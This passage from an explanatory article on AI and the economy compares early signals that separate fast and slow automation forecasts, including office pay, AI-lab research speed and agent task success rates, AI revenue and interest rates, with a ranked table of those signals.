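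Wages could provide a clearer signal if automation accelerates. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5% lower in 2030 than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs is 34% higher. Office and professional pay therefore falls by about a third relative to pay in other jobs. In the modest scenario, the differences are small.

### Research speed inside AI laboratories

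In models where automated research causes explosive growth, AI research has to accelerate before the economy does, so a measure of research speed could give the earliest warning. But laboratories measure it in different ways and publish only some of the results.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. It varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

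In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not accelerated significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

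The two reports are compatible because OpenAI measured success on individual tasks and DeepMind measured overall progress. Suppose that the tasks OpenAI's researchers hand to agents make up a fifth of their work, and that agents complete 46% of those tasks at no cost in human time. Research then becomes only

1 / (1 − 0.2 × 0.46) = 1.10

times as fast. If agents received all of the researchers' work and had the same success rate, research would be 1.85 times as fast. The success rate alone can't show which figure is closer to the truth, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could make the gain smaller still.

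DeepMind's position may already have changed. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. This doesn't directly contradict the October report, since AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster than before. If ideas are becoming harder to find, AI may be keeping progress steady.

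The most useful measure would be how much AI improves for a given amount of staff and computing power. If that rate kept rising, it would support the models in which research accelerates itself, while a steady rate would support slower models, even if agents were completing more tasks every month. Faster progress alone would not show that research is accelerating itself, since laboratories are also buying far more chips.

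### Which signals differ most between the models?

The table ranks the signals by how much the predictions of fast and slow models differ over roughly the next two years. The ranking is a judgement, and it would change over a longer period. By 2030, for example, productivity growth would be among the clearest signals.

| Signal | Slow automation | Fast automation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
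| Research progress for given staff and computing power | Steady or slowing | Accelerates before the economy does | Laboratories publish little comparable data |
| AI revenue | Growth falls to about 50% a year or less | Continues to multiply each year | Falling prices and a few large customers |
| Jobs and pay in office work | Small changes | Large losses relative to other work | Remote work and ordinary hiring cycles |
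| Capital's share of income | Continues its old trend | Rises much faster than before | Prices and other causes unrelated to AI |
| Productivity growth | Up by less than half a point | Only slightly higher at first | Yearly variation and revisions |
| AI investment | High if managers expect a boom | High | Depends on expectations and competition |
| Real interest rates | Little change | Could rise or fall | Economists disagree about the direction |

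The models differ earliest on research progress, so that evidence comes first, but it answers only part of the question. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. An economist who expects bottlenecks could accept that AI research has accelerated and still forecast slow growth. Revenue, jobs and pay are less direct evidence of technical progress, but they can show whether that progress is reaching the rest of the economy.
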